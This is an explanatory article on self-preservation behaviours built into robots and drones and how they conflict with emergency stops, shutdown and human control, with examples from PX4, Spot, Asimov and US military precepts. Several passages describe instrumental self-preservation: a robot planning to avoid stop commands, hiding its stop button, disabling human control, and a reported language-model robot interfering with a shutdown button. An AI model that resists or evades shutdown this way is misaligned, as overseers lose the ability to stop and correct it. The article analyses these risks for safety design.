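# Self-preservation built into autonomous robots and its conflict with shutdown

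## What robots do to protect themselves and how people stop them

In robotics, self-preservation is behaviour that protects a machine from damage, loss or capture. Most robots that move on their own have some form of it. A robot vacuum cleaner backs away from the top of a staircase, and a survey drone flies home when it loses its radio link. Most of these robots also have some way for a person to stop them. The two features are usually compatible, but they sometimes conflict.

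One hypothetical example is a four-legged robot the size of a large dog that patrols a fenced depot at night. It has a camera, a battery, a radio link to a guard in an office, and a red stop button on its back. The American company Boston Dynamics sells a similar robot called Spot.

The depot's owner has good reason to want this robot to protect itself. Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017) pointed out in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* that robots and their loads are valuable property. The Edinburgh computer scientist Robert Fisher added in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that a robot with no such protection would suffer avoidable collisions, overheating and electrical faults, would be vulnerable to reckless people, and would never go for repairs. Engineered self-preservation is behaviour that designers put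 into a robot for these reasons. It requires no fear or awareness. Fisher gives the example of his own vacuum cleaner, which goes back to its charger.

### Where the protection sits

The simplest kind of self-protection is a reflex, a fixed response to something a sensor picks up. iRobot Education's *Reflexes* describes several on the Create 3, a small wheeled teaching robot. When the robot bumps into something, it drives away until the bumper is clear, and when it detects a drop, it moves back from the edge. These reflexes briefly override the user's commands. Most are on by default, and the user can turn each one off with a setting. The patrol robot's quick step back from the edge of a loading dock would be a reflex.

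A failsafe is a preset response to a fault. It can take over a whole mission, whereas a reflex takes over only briefly. PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones, and its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists more than a dozen failsafes. With the recommended battery setting, the drone warns its operator at one charge level, flies home at a lower one, and lands wherever it is at a still lower one. It also compares the flight time left in the battery with the time needed to get home, so a drone that is far away turns back sooner. The operator chooses beforehand whether the drone will hover, return, land, or cut its motors if it loses its communication link with the operator. Most failsafes begin with a short hover so that a person can notice and take over. If two failsafes trigger at once, the drone takes the more severe action.

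A route planner can also protect a robot by penalising dangerous ground. Spot builds the kind of map such a planner needs. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the robot divides the ground around it into a grid and records each cell's distance to the nearest obstacle, using negative numbers for cells inside one. A second grid records whether the robot can step in each cell. A planner can turn these numbers into penalties, add them to each route's length, and pick the route with the lowest total. Suppose the patrol robot can take a 40-metre path, 10 metres of which run beside a drop, or a 55-metre detour. If each metre beside the drop adds a penalty of 3, the short path totals 70 and the robot takes the detour. An onlooker would not see a protective manoeuvre, because the robot never goes near the edge.

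Chiu and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to attackers. In their simulation a drone chases a delivery rover, and the rover keeps a running risk score:

$$r_{TOTAL} = 0.25r_d + 0.25r_p + 0.25r_v + 0.25r_b$$

The first three terms track changes in the drone's distance, sound and approach speed, and the last tracks the rover's battery. As the score passes successive thresholds, the rover flees towards its destination, then flees in zigzags, then looks for shelter. The designers also list playing dead, which means shutting down for a while, and dropping the parcel as a distraction. Many of the configurations kept the drone further away than it stayed from a rover without the mechanism, and in some runs the drone never caught up. The tests used no physical rover, so they demonstrate the idea but give little evidence of how well it would work in a street.

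Lastly, a robot can learn to protect itself. In reinforcement learning, designers score a robot's behaviour during training and an algorithm adjusts its control software to raise the score. If falls and hard knocks lower the score, the trained robot tends to avoid them. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, learned to walk and to get up after a fall through this kind of training in simulation. Learned habits are harder to inspect than the Create 3's reflexes. No single setting turns them off, and the designers chose how to score behaviour but not exactly what the robot would learn.

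### Ways of stopping a robot

An emergency stop is a function, started by one human action, that halts a machine's hazardous motion. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires one on most of the machines it covers. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety company Pilz (2023). The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, so manufacturers can't rely on it alone.

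An abort ends the task but leaves the robot running. If a guard calls off a patrol, for example, the robot walks back to its dock with all its protective behaviour still working. Deactivation is an orderly shutdown when there is no emergency. Spot's command for this sits the robot down gently before turning off motor power.

Flight termination ends a flight even if that means losing the aircraft. In PX4, it turns off all the flight controllers at once and sets every output to a preset value, which might release a parachute. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, the command can come from a ground station or from the drone's own safety checks, for instance when it crosses a virtual boundary. PX4 also supports a cruder kill switch, which stops the motors and lets the drone fall. The operator can reverse the kill command within five seconds.

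Manufacturers use these words loosely, so it helps to ask what happens to the power. The international standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories on that basis, and Universal Robots, a maker of industrial arms, gives a typical use for each:

| Stop category | What happens | Use on an industrial arm | On the patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit | The legs lose power in mid-stride and it drops |
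| 1 | The machine comes to rest, then power goes | The emergency stop button | It halts, sits down and switches off its motors |
| 2 | The machine comes to rest and power stays on | A protective stop | It stands still, balancing, with its motors live |

Walking robots fit the table only roughly. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* offers two stop levels for Spot, one that cuts motor power immediately and one that has the robot stop and sit first. These closely resemble categories 0 and 1. The button on the RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, instead makes all the joints stiffen against outside forces and stop responding to commands, according to the company's *emergency stop procedures*. The robot may then settle to the floor. The company tells users to allow about a metre of stopping distance on flat ground, and more on slopes.

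The purpose of these stops is to bring the robot to a safe state, in which it poses an acceptable risk for its current mode and surroundings. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, that generally means turning the power off. A walking robot without power may fall on someone, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a humanoid's safe state as balanced standing, with the motors and control software still running.

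### Accepting a stop and avoiding one

A robot shows shutdown compliance if it stops on a valid order and does nothing beforehand to prevent anyone from giving that order or to avoid receiving it. Corrigibility is broader and means accepting both correction and shutdown from authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. If the patrol robot halts at every press of its button but quietly restores its old settings whenever a technician changes them, it complies with shutdown but isn't corrigible. The EU regulation comes close to this broader idea by requiring that people always be able to correct machines with self-evolving behaviour, though only for safety.

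Chiu and colleagues designed their rover to flee if someone tried to hack its controls remotely. That is sensible when the hacker is a thief. But such a robot needs a reliable way to tell whether a command is valid and comes from an authorised person, or it will also flee from its owner.

Unlike the engineered behaviors described so far, instrumental self-preservation is avoidance of shutdown that nobody designed. It arises because a system that is off cannot reach its goal. If the patrol robot's software can plan flexibly and has the goal of finishing its round, it might work out that a press of the stop button would leave the round unfinished, and plan to avoid being stopped. This could happen even when a gentle shutdown would leave the hardware undamaged. Such a robot might even wreck a leg to keep going, which is the kind of damage engineered self-preservation is meant to prevent.

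Engineered and instrumental self-preservation can occur in the same machine. Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, an example of the engineered kind, requires a robot to protect its own existence so long as this doesn't conflict with protecting people or obeying them. Fisher doubted that these conditions would hold in a capable machine. A software error could disable them, or the machine could decide that they were not to its advantage and reason about how to disable them. In the second case, the machine would still have its designers' rule to protect itself, but an instrumental motive would have led it to remove the rule's limits.

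### Four collisions

**Stopping the robot can damage it.** Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes Spot drop, and encourages users to choose the stop that sits the robot down first. A PX4 drone falls out of the sky if its pilot uses the kill switch in flight. Neither robot resists the order, but the person giving it faces a conflict, because they may hesitate to press a button that could break an expensive robot, and the gentler stop takes longer.

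**A protective routine outranks or refuses the order.** The Create 3 has cliff sensors only at the front, so it will reverse only a short way, over ground it has just crossed. According to iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, if a user keeps reversing past the warning light, the robot brakes and accepts no more reverse commands until someone has driven it forward for a while. The user can disable this limit, but the robot temporarily restores it whenever it runs one of its built-in autonomous behaviours. While the Create 3 only refuses to move, PX4 can ignore an order to stop. Its disarm switch turns off the motors, but in autonomous flight the drone ignores the switch until it has landed, because pressing it by accident would otherwise bring the drone down. Both products also have a stronger command. PX4 has a kill switch, and the Create 3 has an emergency stop that turns off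 the wheels so that no reflex can move the robot.

**The routine runs when the robot cannot receive orders.** If the patrol robot walks behind a steel warehouse and loses its radio link, it can either stop where it is or walk home with nobody able to call it off. Spot's stop service requires each registered controller to keep answering a numerical challenge from the robot, and cuts power to the motors if one misses its deadline. The EU regulation likewise requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time. A drone cannot stop in mid-air, so PX4 lets it fly home on its own, and the operator cannot intervene until some link returns. Spot may not stop promptly either, because its settings allow its main controller a deadline as long as 65,530 seconds, about 18 hours. Since version 3.3 of its software, the robot can also operate without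 the stop service.

**The robot acts in advance to keep a shutdown order from reaching it.** The patrol robot might favour routes where its radio signal is weak, or rest with its stop button against a wall. It would never disobey an order, so a log of its orders would show nothing wrong. The routines in the Create 3, PX4 and Spot don't work this way, because they respond to a drop, a low battery or a lost radio signal and take no account of what a person is about to do. Instrumental self-preservation could produce this behaviour, as could an ordinary route planner whose designers carelessly counted every stop as a loss. Researchers have also reported that a language model controlling a robot dog interfered with a shutdown button.

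Engineers hold that a robot should protect itself but that a person's order to stop should take priority, and the US military's safety guide for unmanned systems takes the same position. Military users disagree about how hard a robot should work to survive, since some robots are too expensive or too secret to lose and others are attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing them. AI theorists hold that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, even if no one built self-protection into it.

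## The engineers' position: self-protection ranked below orders

The idea that a robot may protect itself only as far as its orders allow comes from fiction. According to the Australian consultant Roger Clarke, Isaac Asimov worked out three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Read literally, the laws always rank obedience above survival, but in the story that introduced them, a robot fails both to carry out its order and to get away from the danger.

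### A robot that goes in circles

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) follows two engineers, Powell and Donovan, on Mercury in a station whose protection from the sun is failing. They need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away, and five hours later Speedy is still running in circles around the pool. Volcanic gas is seeping out nearby, and the carbon monoxide in it corrodes iron, Speedy's main material. Because this model costs as much as a battleship, its manufacturer has strengthened its Third Law. In the brains of Asimov's robots, the laws act as opposing forces of varying strength. Donovan's casual order produced a weak force towards the pool, and the danger produces a strong one away from it.

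A simple model shows why Speedy gets stuck. Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength *a*, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of *k*/*r*², where *r* is its distance from the pool in metres. The two balance when

$$a = \frac{k}{r^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{k}{a}}$$

With *k* = 400 and *a* = 1, the robot settles 20 metres from the pool. At 10 metres, the push rises to 4 and drives the robot back out, while at 40 metres it falls to 0.25 and the order pulls the robot back in. The model is the same on every side of the pool, so the robot can wander anywhere on the circle.

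The engineers first try to free Speedy by increasing the danger. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind it, and the acid gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy retreats, then drifts back as the gas disperses. In the model, doubling *k* only widens the circle from 20 metres to about 28. A firmer order also only changes the circle's size. Making *a* four times as strong shrinks the circle to 10 metres, and a hundred times as strong shrinks it to 2, but the push away from the pool grows without limit as the robot gets closer, so no order of finite strength gets it to the selenium.

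Powell finally walks out into the lethal sunlight, and the First Law overrides both of the other forces. Donovan then orders Speedy to get selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes. But he sent it to a different pool, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems that firm orders work.

A strict ranking has no balance point. The robot first rules out every action that would fail to carry out the order, then chooses the least dangerous of those that remain. It might pick the side of the pool with the least gas, but it would go in whether *k* was 400 or 4 million. Asimov's written laws are a strict ranking, but his robots' brains add forces together, and Speedy's trouble comes from that mismatch. A real design team could make the same mistake by writing "orders come first" in its requirements and then building a controller that adds up scores.

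The strict ranking also has a drawback. Under it, Speedy would have obeyed Donovan's order for a routine errand and gone into corrosive gas that Donovan didn't know was there. Donovan could have lost the robot, and with it his only means of repairing the station.

### How a robot chooses between behaviours

Many real controllers work like Speedy's brain. The patrol robot's route planner, for instance, gave the short path beside the drop a total of 70 and so chose the 55-metre detour. Suppose the designers represent an order as a 20-point bonus, subtracted from the path's total. If a guard orders the robot to take the short path, that path's total falls to 50 and the robot obeys. Months later an engineer makes the robot more careful, perhaps after a fall, by raising the penalty for drops from 3 points a metre to 4. The short path now totals 60 even with the bonus, so the robot takes the detour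 despite the same order. The engineer has made the robot less obedient without meaning to.

Designers can make a weighted sum behave like a ranking if they cap the danger penalty and give orders more weight than the maximum penalty. With a cap of 4 points a metre, any bonus above 25 ensures that the robot obeys on this route. But a longer drop would need a larger bonus, so obedience is guaranteed only if the designers haven't underestimated the worst case.

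Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed layered control in the 1980s, with each layer a complete behaviour connecting sensors to motors. The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a higher one makes it explore. A higher layer can suppress signals in a lower one, and the lower layers keep working if a higher one fails. The wiring determines which behaviour takes priority, not a total score, so a change in one layer's settings can't reverse the outcome unnoticed. Layering alone doesn't determine whether a person's order overrides a protective reflex. Designers can wire it either way, and on the Create 3 the reflexes usually take priority.

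Strict priority is the easiest of these methods to check, because an inspector can test whether any input lets a lower-ranked behaviour block a higher-ranked one. Its weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake, so a trivial order outranks the survival of an expensive robot. The controller also needs a clear test of whether an action conflicts with an order, which is hard to write for "keep an eye on the north gate" but much easier for an order to stop. A robot can also combine these methods, using a weighted sum to choose its route, layers for its reflexes, and strict priority for the stop command.

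### Why engineers treat self-protection as a safety feature

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines safety to cover damage to equipment and its loss, as well as death and injury. By this definition, a robot that steers round a wall is performing a safety function even if nobody is nearby. Protecting the robot often protects people too, since a vehicle that rolls over can injure someone walking beside it.

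In 2009, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University wrote that it was surprising how little protection many expensive robots had, when even a cheap robot vacuum cleaner could detect stairs. Robots for bomb disposal and other military work often left everything to a remote operator, who might be tired or overloaded and who saw events late through a poor display. Murphy and Woods compared this to making an astronaut on another planet wait for mission control's permission to duck. Engineers had long known a remedy called guarded motion, in which a person drives but onboard software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. With guarded motion, Speedy could have stopped at the edge of the gas, reported the danger, and gone in only if Donovan confirmed the order.

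Murphy and Woods also proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. According to Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?*, the first says that people may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as that protection provides a smooth transfer of control to other agents and is consistent with the first two laws. *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* gives the example of a Mars rover that automatically avoids driving off a cliff unless its human operators specifically tell it to.

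The condition about transferring control goes further than Asimov's ranking because it requires the transfer to be smooth. A robot could obey an order to hand over control by letting go halfway through a swerve, leaving the operator with a vehicle already sliding towards a ditch. It would have put the order first, as Asimov's laws require, but would not have met this condition. Designers therefore have to plan how each protective manoeuvre can end early and what the operator needs to know at that moment.

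Murphy and Woods's second law, however, is weaker than Asimov's. A robot that responds to people according to their roles may ignore a hacker, or ask a supervisor to confirm an order when someone exceeds their authority. That helps the delivery rover tell its owner from a thief. But Murphy and Woods also accepted that a person with a legitimate role might not always have complete control. They wrote that when there is very little time to react, a pilot may not be allowed to override some of the automatic commands that keep an aircraft within its limits. Their position is closer to deciding beforehand who has control in each situation than to always putting orders first.

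### The Pentagon's precepts

The 2021 guide comes closer to Asimov's ranking. It replaced a 2007 version and contains 36 precepts, with codes beginning PSP for programme managers, OSP for operation and DSP for design. The precepts are advisory and separate from binding policy and law. A programme can depart from any of them if it documents its engineering reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk.

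PSP-5 is the broadest of the precepts on human control. It calls for programme managers to ensure that an unmanned system's design and operation do not allow authorised human command or control to be subverted. The accompanying explanation permits periods of autonomous operation but never lets the machine override human control or a person's request to regain it. In one example, a vehicle learning to get round obstructions deactivates human control, then has a collision the operator could have prevented.

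This example goes further than Asimov's laws. A robot that ranks survival below the orders it receives can satisfy that ranking by receiving fewer orders. The vehicle in the example disobeys nobody, because it removes the means of giving it orders before anyone tries to use them. Unlike "obey," the word "subversion" covers that case. The vehicle's task is also protective, which makes this a rare official description of engineered self-preservation turning into a loss of control.

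The US Department of Defense allowed for the possibility that good design might not prevent such cases. According to the same explanation, a machine's goals and measures of success may diverge from those of the people in charge, and it is "completely unknown" whether designers can prevent this while achieving full autonomy. Programme managers therefore have to make sure that people stay in command if the goals or measures do diverge.

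PSP-7 gives the safety of personnel priority over preserving an unmanned system. Under hostile fire, the machine should defend them even if doing so could cause it catastrophic damage. This matches Asimov's ranking of the First Law above the Third.

Two other precepts cover abort functions. Under DSP-8, designers should include an abort function that takes the system to a safe state. It can apply to movement, machine learning, autonomous behaviour or a weapon's firing sequence, and a person can always revoke autonomous operation. If one machine misses a command meant for its whole group, the operator must be able to abort that machine individually. Under OSP-10, the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". The function should be separate from the AI software and bypass any AI function that would otherwise prevent the abort.

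The qualification in OSP-10 weakens it. "Feasible" is reasonable, since a submarine drone may be out of reach of any signal, but the explanation does not define "appropriate". A designer could decide that aborting is inappropriate whenever it would mean losing the machine, and self-protection would then outrank orders in exactly the cases the ranking was meant to settle.

DSP-7, which covers changes between a system's modes and states, raises a similar difficulty. According to its explanation, the system should reject any command that is not valid for its current state and notify the operator at once. This would prevent a drone from obeying a "fold wings" command in mid-air, for example. But a robot that rejects an authorised person's command appears to violate PSP-5, and Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, listed the refusal of an otherwise legitimate order among the worries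 about military robots.

The two precepts are compatible if people decide in advance which commands are valid in which states, and if every state has at least one valid way to stop the robot. Suppose a guard tells the patrol robot to sit while it is on a staircase. Its designers have marked sitting as invalid on stairs because the robot would tumble, so it rejects the command and reports the rejection. This is acceptable as long as the guard has another command that makes it stand still and, as a last resort, a way to cut its power. PX4 follows this pattern, since its kill switch still works when the autopilot ignores the disarm switch.

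Without that second condition, designers could write "would damage the robot" into DSP-7's test of validity, and the robot could then refuse to stop while still complying with the precept. The problem is worse for machines that learn. The guide warns that they may create new states and even new modes as they operate, which makes standard safety analysis harder. Engineers cannot check which stops work in a state that does not yet exist when they draw up the list.

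### A robot whose rules put survival first

One group of engineers deliberately reversed the ranking. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) described a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposed tasks for one-armed robots on wheels in offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 task attempts, with each person supervising three to five of the mobile robots at a time. The language model had to follow a written "robot constitution" based on Asimov's laws, with the Second and Third Laws swapped so that self-protection outranked orders. The team explained that the robots needed more protection from people requesting dangerous tasks than people needed from the robots.

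The team also dropped the First Law's clause about harm through inaction, because the robots could do little and the team did not want to bias them towards inaction. The clause also causes trouble in *Runaround*, where one of the older robots comes to rescue Powell when he is out in the sunlight. He orders it to stop, but it keeps coming because protecting him ranks above obeying him. Asimov's ranking therefore lets a robot refuse a stop command for a person's own good, which PSP-5 would forbid.

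The AutoRT swap went against the engineers' position only in the choice of tasks. A language model used the constitution to propose tasks and then to filter out unsuitable ones. Putting survival first could at worst lead to the refusal of a requested task that would endanger the robot. Stopping relied on separate controls. Every robot had a physical emergency stop button and paused automatically if the force on its joints passed a threshold. Unless the workspace was barricaded, a person also had to keep all the robots in sight. Ahn and colleagues added these controls because even correct prompting of a language model does not guarantee safety.

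In effect, stop commands came first, self-protection second and task orders third. This seems a better ranking than Asimov's for many robots. Refusing a task that would damage the robot usually just delays someone, while refusing to stop can injure someone. The ranking also helps keep a robot from being destroyed on a careless errand, as Speedy could have been. It would suit a military robot less well, since a commander may have good reason to send one into danger, and under PSP-7 it should accept destruction to protect people. The swapped order has not become standard, either. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which measures how well AI models judge whether an instruction is desirable, with and without a written constitution, gives the three laws in Asimov's original order.

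### When protection takes over from the operator

Some widely used products rank self-protection above the operator's orders, at least for a time. Many consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI start to land when the battery holds only enough charge to get down from their current height. The pilot can't cancel the landing, but can steer the drone sideways and slow its descent, for instance to keep it out of a lake. If the pilot could keep the drone in the air, it would fall a few minutes later, so overriding the pilot also protects anyone underneath.

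Obstacle braking is easier to override. Many DJI drones stop short of a wall even if the pilot keeps pushing the stick forward. The pilot can turn this protection off in the settings or by switching to the fast Sport mode. This is a form of guarded motion in which the pilot gives the explicit order to override the protection in advance.

Both functions override an order to keep going, but neither prevents the pilot from ending the flight, so they are compatible with a rule that gives stop commands priority. The Create 3's limit on reversing works the same way. PX4's disarm switch is a harder case because it is a kind of stop.

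The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, runs in the background on American F-16 fighters and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path touches the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The F-16 carries a pilot, so this protects a person as well as a machine. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credited the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. According to Air Combat Command, one of them was a student who had lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft recovered. No ranking of orders against protection could have helped him, because he was in no condition to give an order, and he survived because the system acted without one.

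Accounts differ on whether a conscious pilot can stop the manoeuvre. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the pilot can stop it at any time, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also mentions an override. But Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* describes the system as locking the pilot's controls until the aircraft has cleared the terrain. Both could be true if the system ignores ordinary stick movements but responds to a separate override. The base that tested the system and the company that helped develop it are the better sources, so the pilot probably can stop the manoeuvre. The pilot's checklist also includes checking beforehand that the system is on, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

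Hobbs and Li use Auto GCAS as an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller when the system is about to cross set limits. The complex controller could be a neural network, and the 2021 guide recommends this arrangement for keeping AI behaviour within bounds. In the F-16, however, the complex controller is the pilot. The same design can therefore restrict a person as well as a machine, so calling a system "run-time assured" does not establish that a person can stop it. An inspector also has to check whether the person's stop command passes through the monitor or bypasses it.

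The developers of Auto GCAS dealt with this by ranking its requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which put the system's purpose last. Hobbs and Li explain that it acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely disturbs a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Waiting that long reduces the safety margin, but if the system acted earlier, pilots might find it a nuisance and turn it off. In one study of pilots' trust in a system of this kind, a pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn it off after a single mistake.

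## The military dispute: robots built to survive and robots built to be lost

Auto GCAS saves a pilot as well as an aircraft. When nobody is on board, only the value of the machine itself can justify protecting a military robot, and military users disagree about that value. Some think a costly, scarce or secret robot should work hard to survive, while others think a robot's main advantage over a soldier is that it doesn't have to survive.

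Both views can come out of the same arithmetic. Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge, and the direct route runs for 30 kilometres within range of a missile battery. If the battery has a 2% chance of shooting the drone down in each of those kilometres, the drone's chance of getting through is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

The expected loss on the direct route is the 45% chance of losing the drone multiplied by its value. For a $100 million drone, that is $45 million, which would justify a very long detour. For a $50,000 drone, it is about $23,000, which the commander may gladly accept to get the photographs an hour sooner. The same route planner would therefore send the expensive drone around the battery and the cheap one straight past it.

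Much of the dispute is therefore about what value to assign to such a drone, and the purchase price is only a starting point. The drone is worth more to a commander who has only two, because losing one halves the fleet. If it carries secret equipment, its capture may do more harm than its sinking.

### Robots worth bringing home

DSP-12 in the US Department of Defense's 2021 guide calls for designs that allow safe recovery "if recovery is intended". The department explains that unmanned systems are typically valuable because of their cost, the sensitive information they hold, and the use an enemy could make of them after capture. Lin and colleagues had already warned in 2009 that enemies might capture or hack military robots and turn them on their former owners.

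The robot's cost is the only reason to keep it intact. An owner worried mainly about capture might prefer that a drone erase its memory and dive into the sea rather than risk the flight home, because an enemy could then neither recover its data nor use it. The guide allows for this choice in DSP-11, which covers serious failures and lets designers have a robot that loses its command link either move to a safe zone or crash in one.

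Recovery can also be dangerous. In the guide's example, a drone tries to release a weapon, fails, and returns with it still attached. The design should then let people make the weapon safe. Another precept, OSP-7, would let the operator choose a different recovery point during the mission, which could keep such a drone away from a crowded base.

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US reconnaissance drone. American officials blamed a malfunction for the loss. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's communications and fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its own base. Nobody has independently confirmed this. If it is true, Iran captured the drone by exploiting the routine meant to bring it home. Iran later built drones with the same flying-wing shape.

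In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up a US Navy underwater glider in the South China Sea while the American ship that operated it was nearby, trying to recover it. China returned it within a week. Gliders of this kind move at walking pace or less, so it could not have fled. Elaborate self-protection would have made sense for the RQ-170, but very little sense for a glider that cost about $150,000 and was collecting unclassified ocean data.

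### How a robot evades an attack

Planning a route round known threats works only if the map of those threats is right. Once an attack has begun, a robot can try to dodge. An interceptor's guidance system steers towards a predicted meeting point, so each unexpected turn by the target forces the interceptor to turn too, and a sharp turn at the last moment may leave it unable to follow. Dodging too early gives the interceptor time to correct its course.

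Reactions like these have to be fast. *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025) describes a controller modelled on neuroscience, which distinguishes a quick pathway for immediate defence from a slower one that draws on reasoning and experience. According to Politecnico di Torino, the controller imitates the quick pathway's fear response and combines reinforcement learning with predictive control, which repeatedly calculates ahead to choose the next movement.

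A robot can also retreat, temporarily giving up its task, or hide. An aircraft can hide from radar by flying behind a ridge or by having a shape that reflects little of the radar's energy back. In May 2025 the US Air Force's chief of staff published a chart that credited the service's two prototype uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, with stealth. Stealth is built into the airframe and involves no decision in flight, so it can't conflict with an operator's order the way a dodge or a retreat can.

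In 2024 Russia was experimenting with ways to protect its reconnaissance drones from Ukrainian interceptors, and by September 2026 some Russian drones were carrying net guns for use against them, according to Militarnyi's *Russian UAVs Begin Using Net Guns to Counter Interceptor Drones*. Firing a net at another machine raises few legal problems, but a drone that fired at people would raise more.

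### A simulated chase

Public evidence on how well such behaviour works in combat is hard to find. The delivery rover that Chiu and colleagues simulated is civilian, but their study compared fleeing and hiding with doing nothing. Self-preservation performed worse than its designers had hoped.

The team generated 150 sets of starting positions and ran each with three versions of the rover. One could flee, zigzag and shelter, one could only flee, and one did not react to the drone. Each version faced a persistent drone, which kept up the chase, and a cautious one, which broke off in time to fly home on its remaining battery. There were 900 runs in total, each lasting up to 80 seconds. The drone flew at half a metre per second, the same as the rover's normal speed, and captured the rover by coming within 15 centimetres. Each protective behaviour doubled the rover's speed.

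| Drone | Rover's behaviour | Runs reaching the destination | Runs ending in capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Flee, zigzag or shelter | 116 of 150 | 32 |
| Persistent | Flee only | 138 of 150 | 12 |
| Persistent | Ignore the drone | 138 of 150 | 11 |
| Cautious | Flee, zigzag or shelter | 143 of 150 | 6 |
| Cautious | Flee only | 145 of 150 | 2 |
| Cautious | Ignore the drone | 145 of 150 | 5 |

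The persistent drone caught the rover with the most defences almost three times as often as it caught the rover with none. Chiu and colleagues found two reasons. The shelter sometimes lay in the drone's direction, so the rover drove towards its attacker. The rover also kept switching between the shelter and its destination as the risk score rose and fell, which let the drone close in. The drone caught the undefended rover from 11 starting positions, and the rover got through from 138. With the full set of defences, the rover escaped from 8 of those 11 positions but was caught from 29 of the 138.

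Fleeing alone did better, but it didn't increase deliveries. It reduced captures by the cautious drone from 5 to 2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The results for distance were more favourable. Against the persistent drone, the rover with all the defences increased its distance from the drone in 97 of 118 runs, and the rover that only fled did so in 114 of 138. The paper does not give the distances in metres. Its counts also exclude every run that ended in capture, which favours the version that the drone caught most often.

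The risk score itself may have been faulty. The rover's distance score, *s*, is 100 divided by its distance from the drone in metres. To measure how fast the danger is growing, the published formula takes five readings, one second apart, and calculates

$$\nabla s = \frac{\sum (s_i-\mu_s)(t_i-\mu_t)}{\sum (s_i-\mu_s)^2}$$

where *t* is time and each *μ* is an average. The usual formula for a slope has the variation in time on the bottom, but this one has the variation in the score. If the score rises steadily by 1 point a second, the formula gives 1. If it rises by only 0.1 points a second, the formula gives 10, so a slow approach looks more dangerous than a fast one. The sound and speed terms have the same form. This could also explain another oddity. Each term was supposed to stay between 0 and 1, which would keep the total below 1 as well, yet the rover began to zigzag at a total of 30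 and to seek shelter at 40, and it did both in many runs. The simulation's code may not match the printed formula, but if it does, the rover was often responding to the wrong danger.

The comparison also lacks a rover that drives at double speed all the time. The threshold for fleeing was so low that the rover fled in 148 of 150 runs against the persistent drone, so any benefit may have come from the extra speed rather than from the risk score. Better-designed defences might do well, but given this evidence, designers shouldn't assume that adding protective behaviours makes a robot more likely to survive, let alone finish its job.

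### Robots that can afford to wait

The ethical case for building robots without self-protection starts by comparing them with the soldiers they would replace. A soldier alone at a checkpoint, for example, may see a car approaching at speed and not know whether the driver is a bomber or just missed the sign. Waiting to find out could get the soldier killed. The Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that an armed robot in this position could hold its fire, because it does not "need to have self-preservation as a foremost drive, if at all". A commander could also sacrifice it without hesitation.

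A simple model makes the argument more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the driver is a bomber, *L* the loss if a bomber gets through, and *H* the harm of killing an innocent driver. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting only if

$$pL > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{H}{H+L}$$

If only the soldier's life is at stake and it counts the same as the driver's, the threshold is 50%. If the soldier is replaced by a robot that counts for a hundredth as much, the threshold rises to 99%. The threshold falls as the robot's value rises, reaching 80% if its designers treat it as worth a quarter of a life because it is rare or secret. A robot built to survive at almost any cost would therefore lose much of the restraint that Arkin hoped for.

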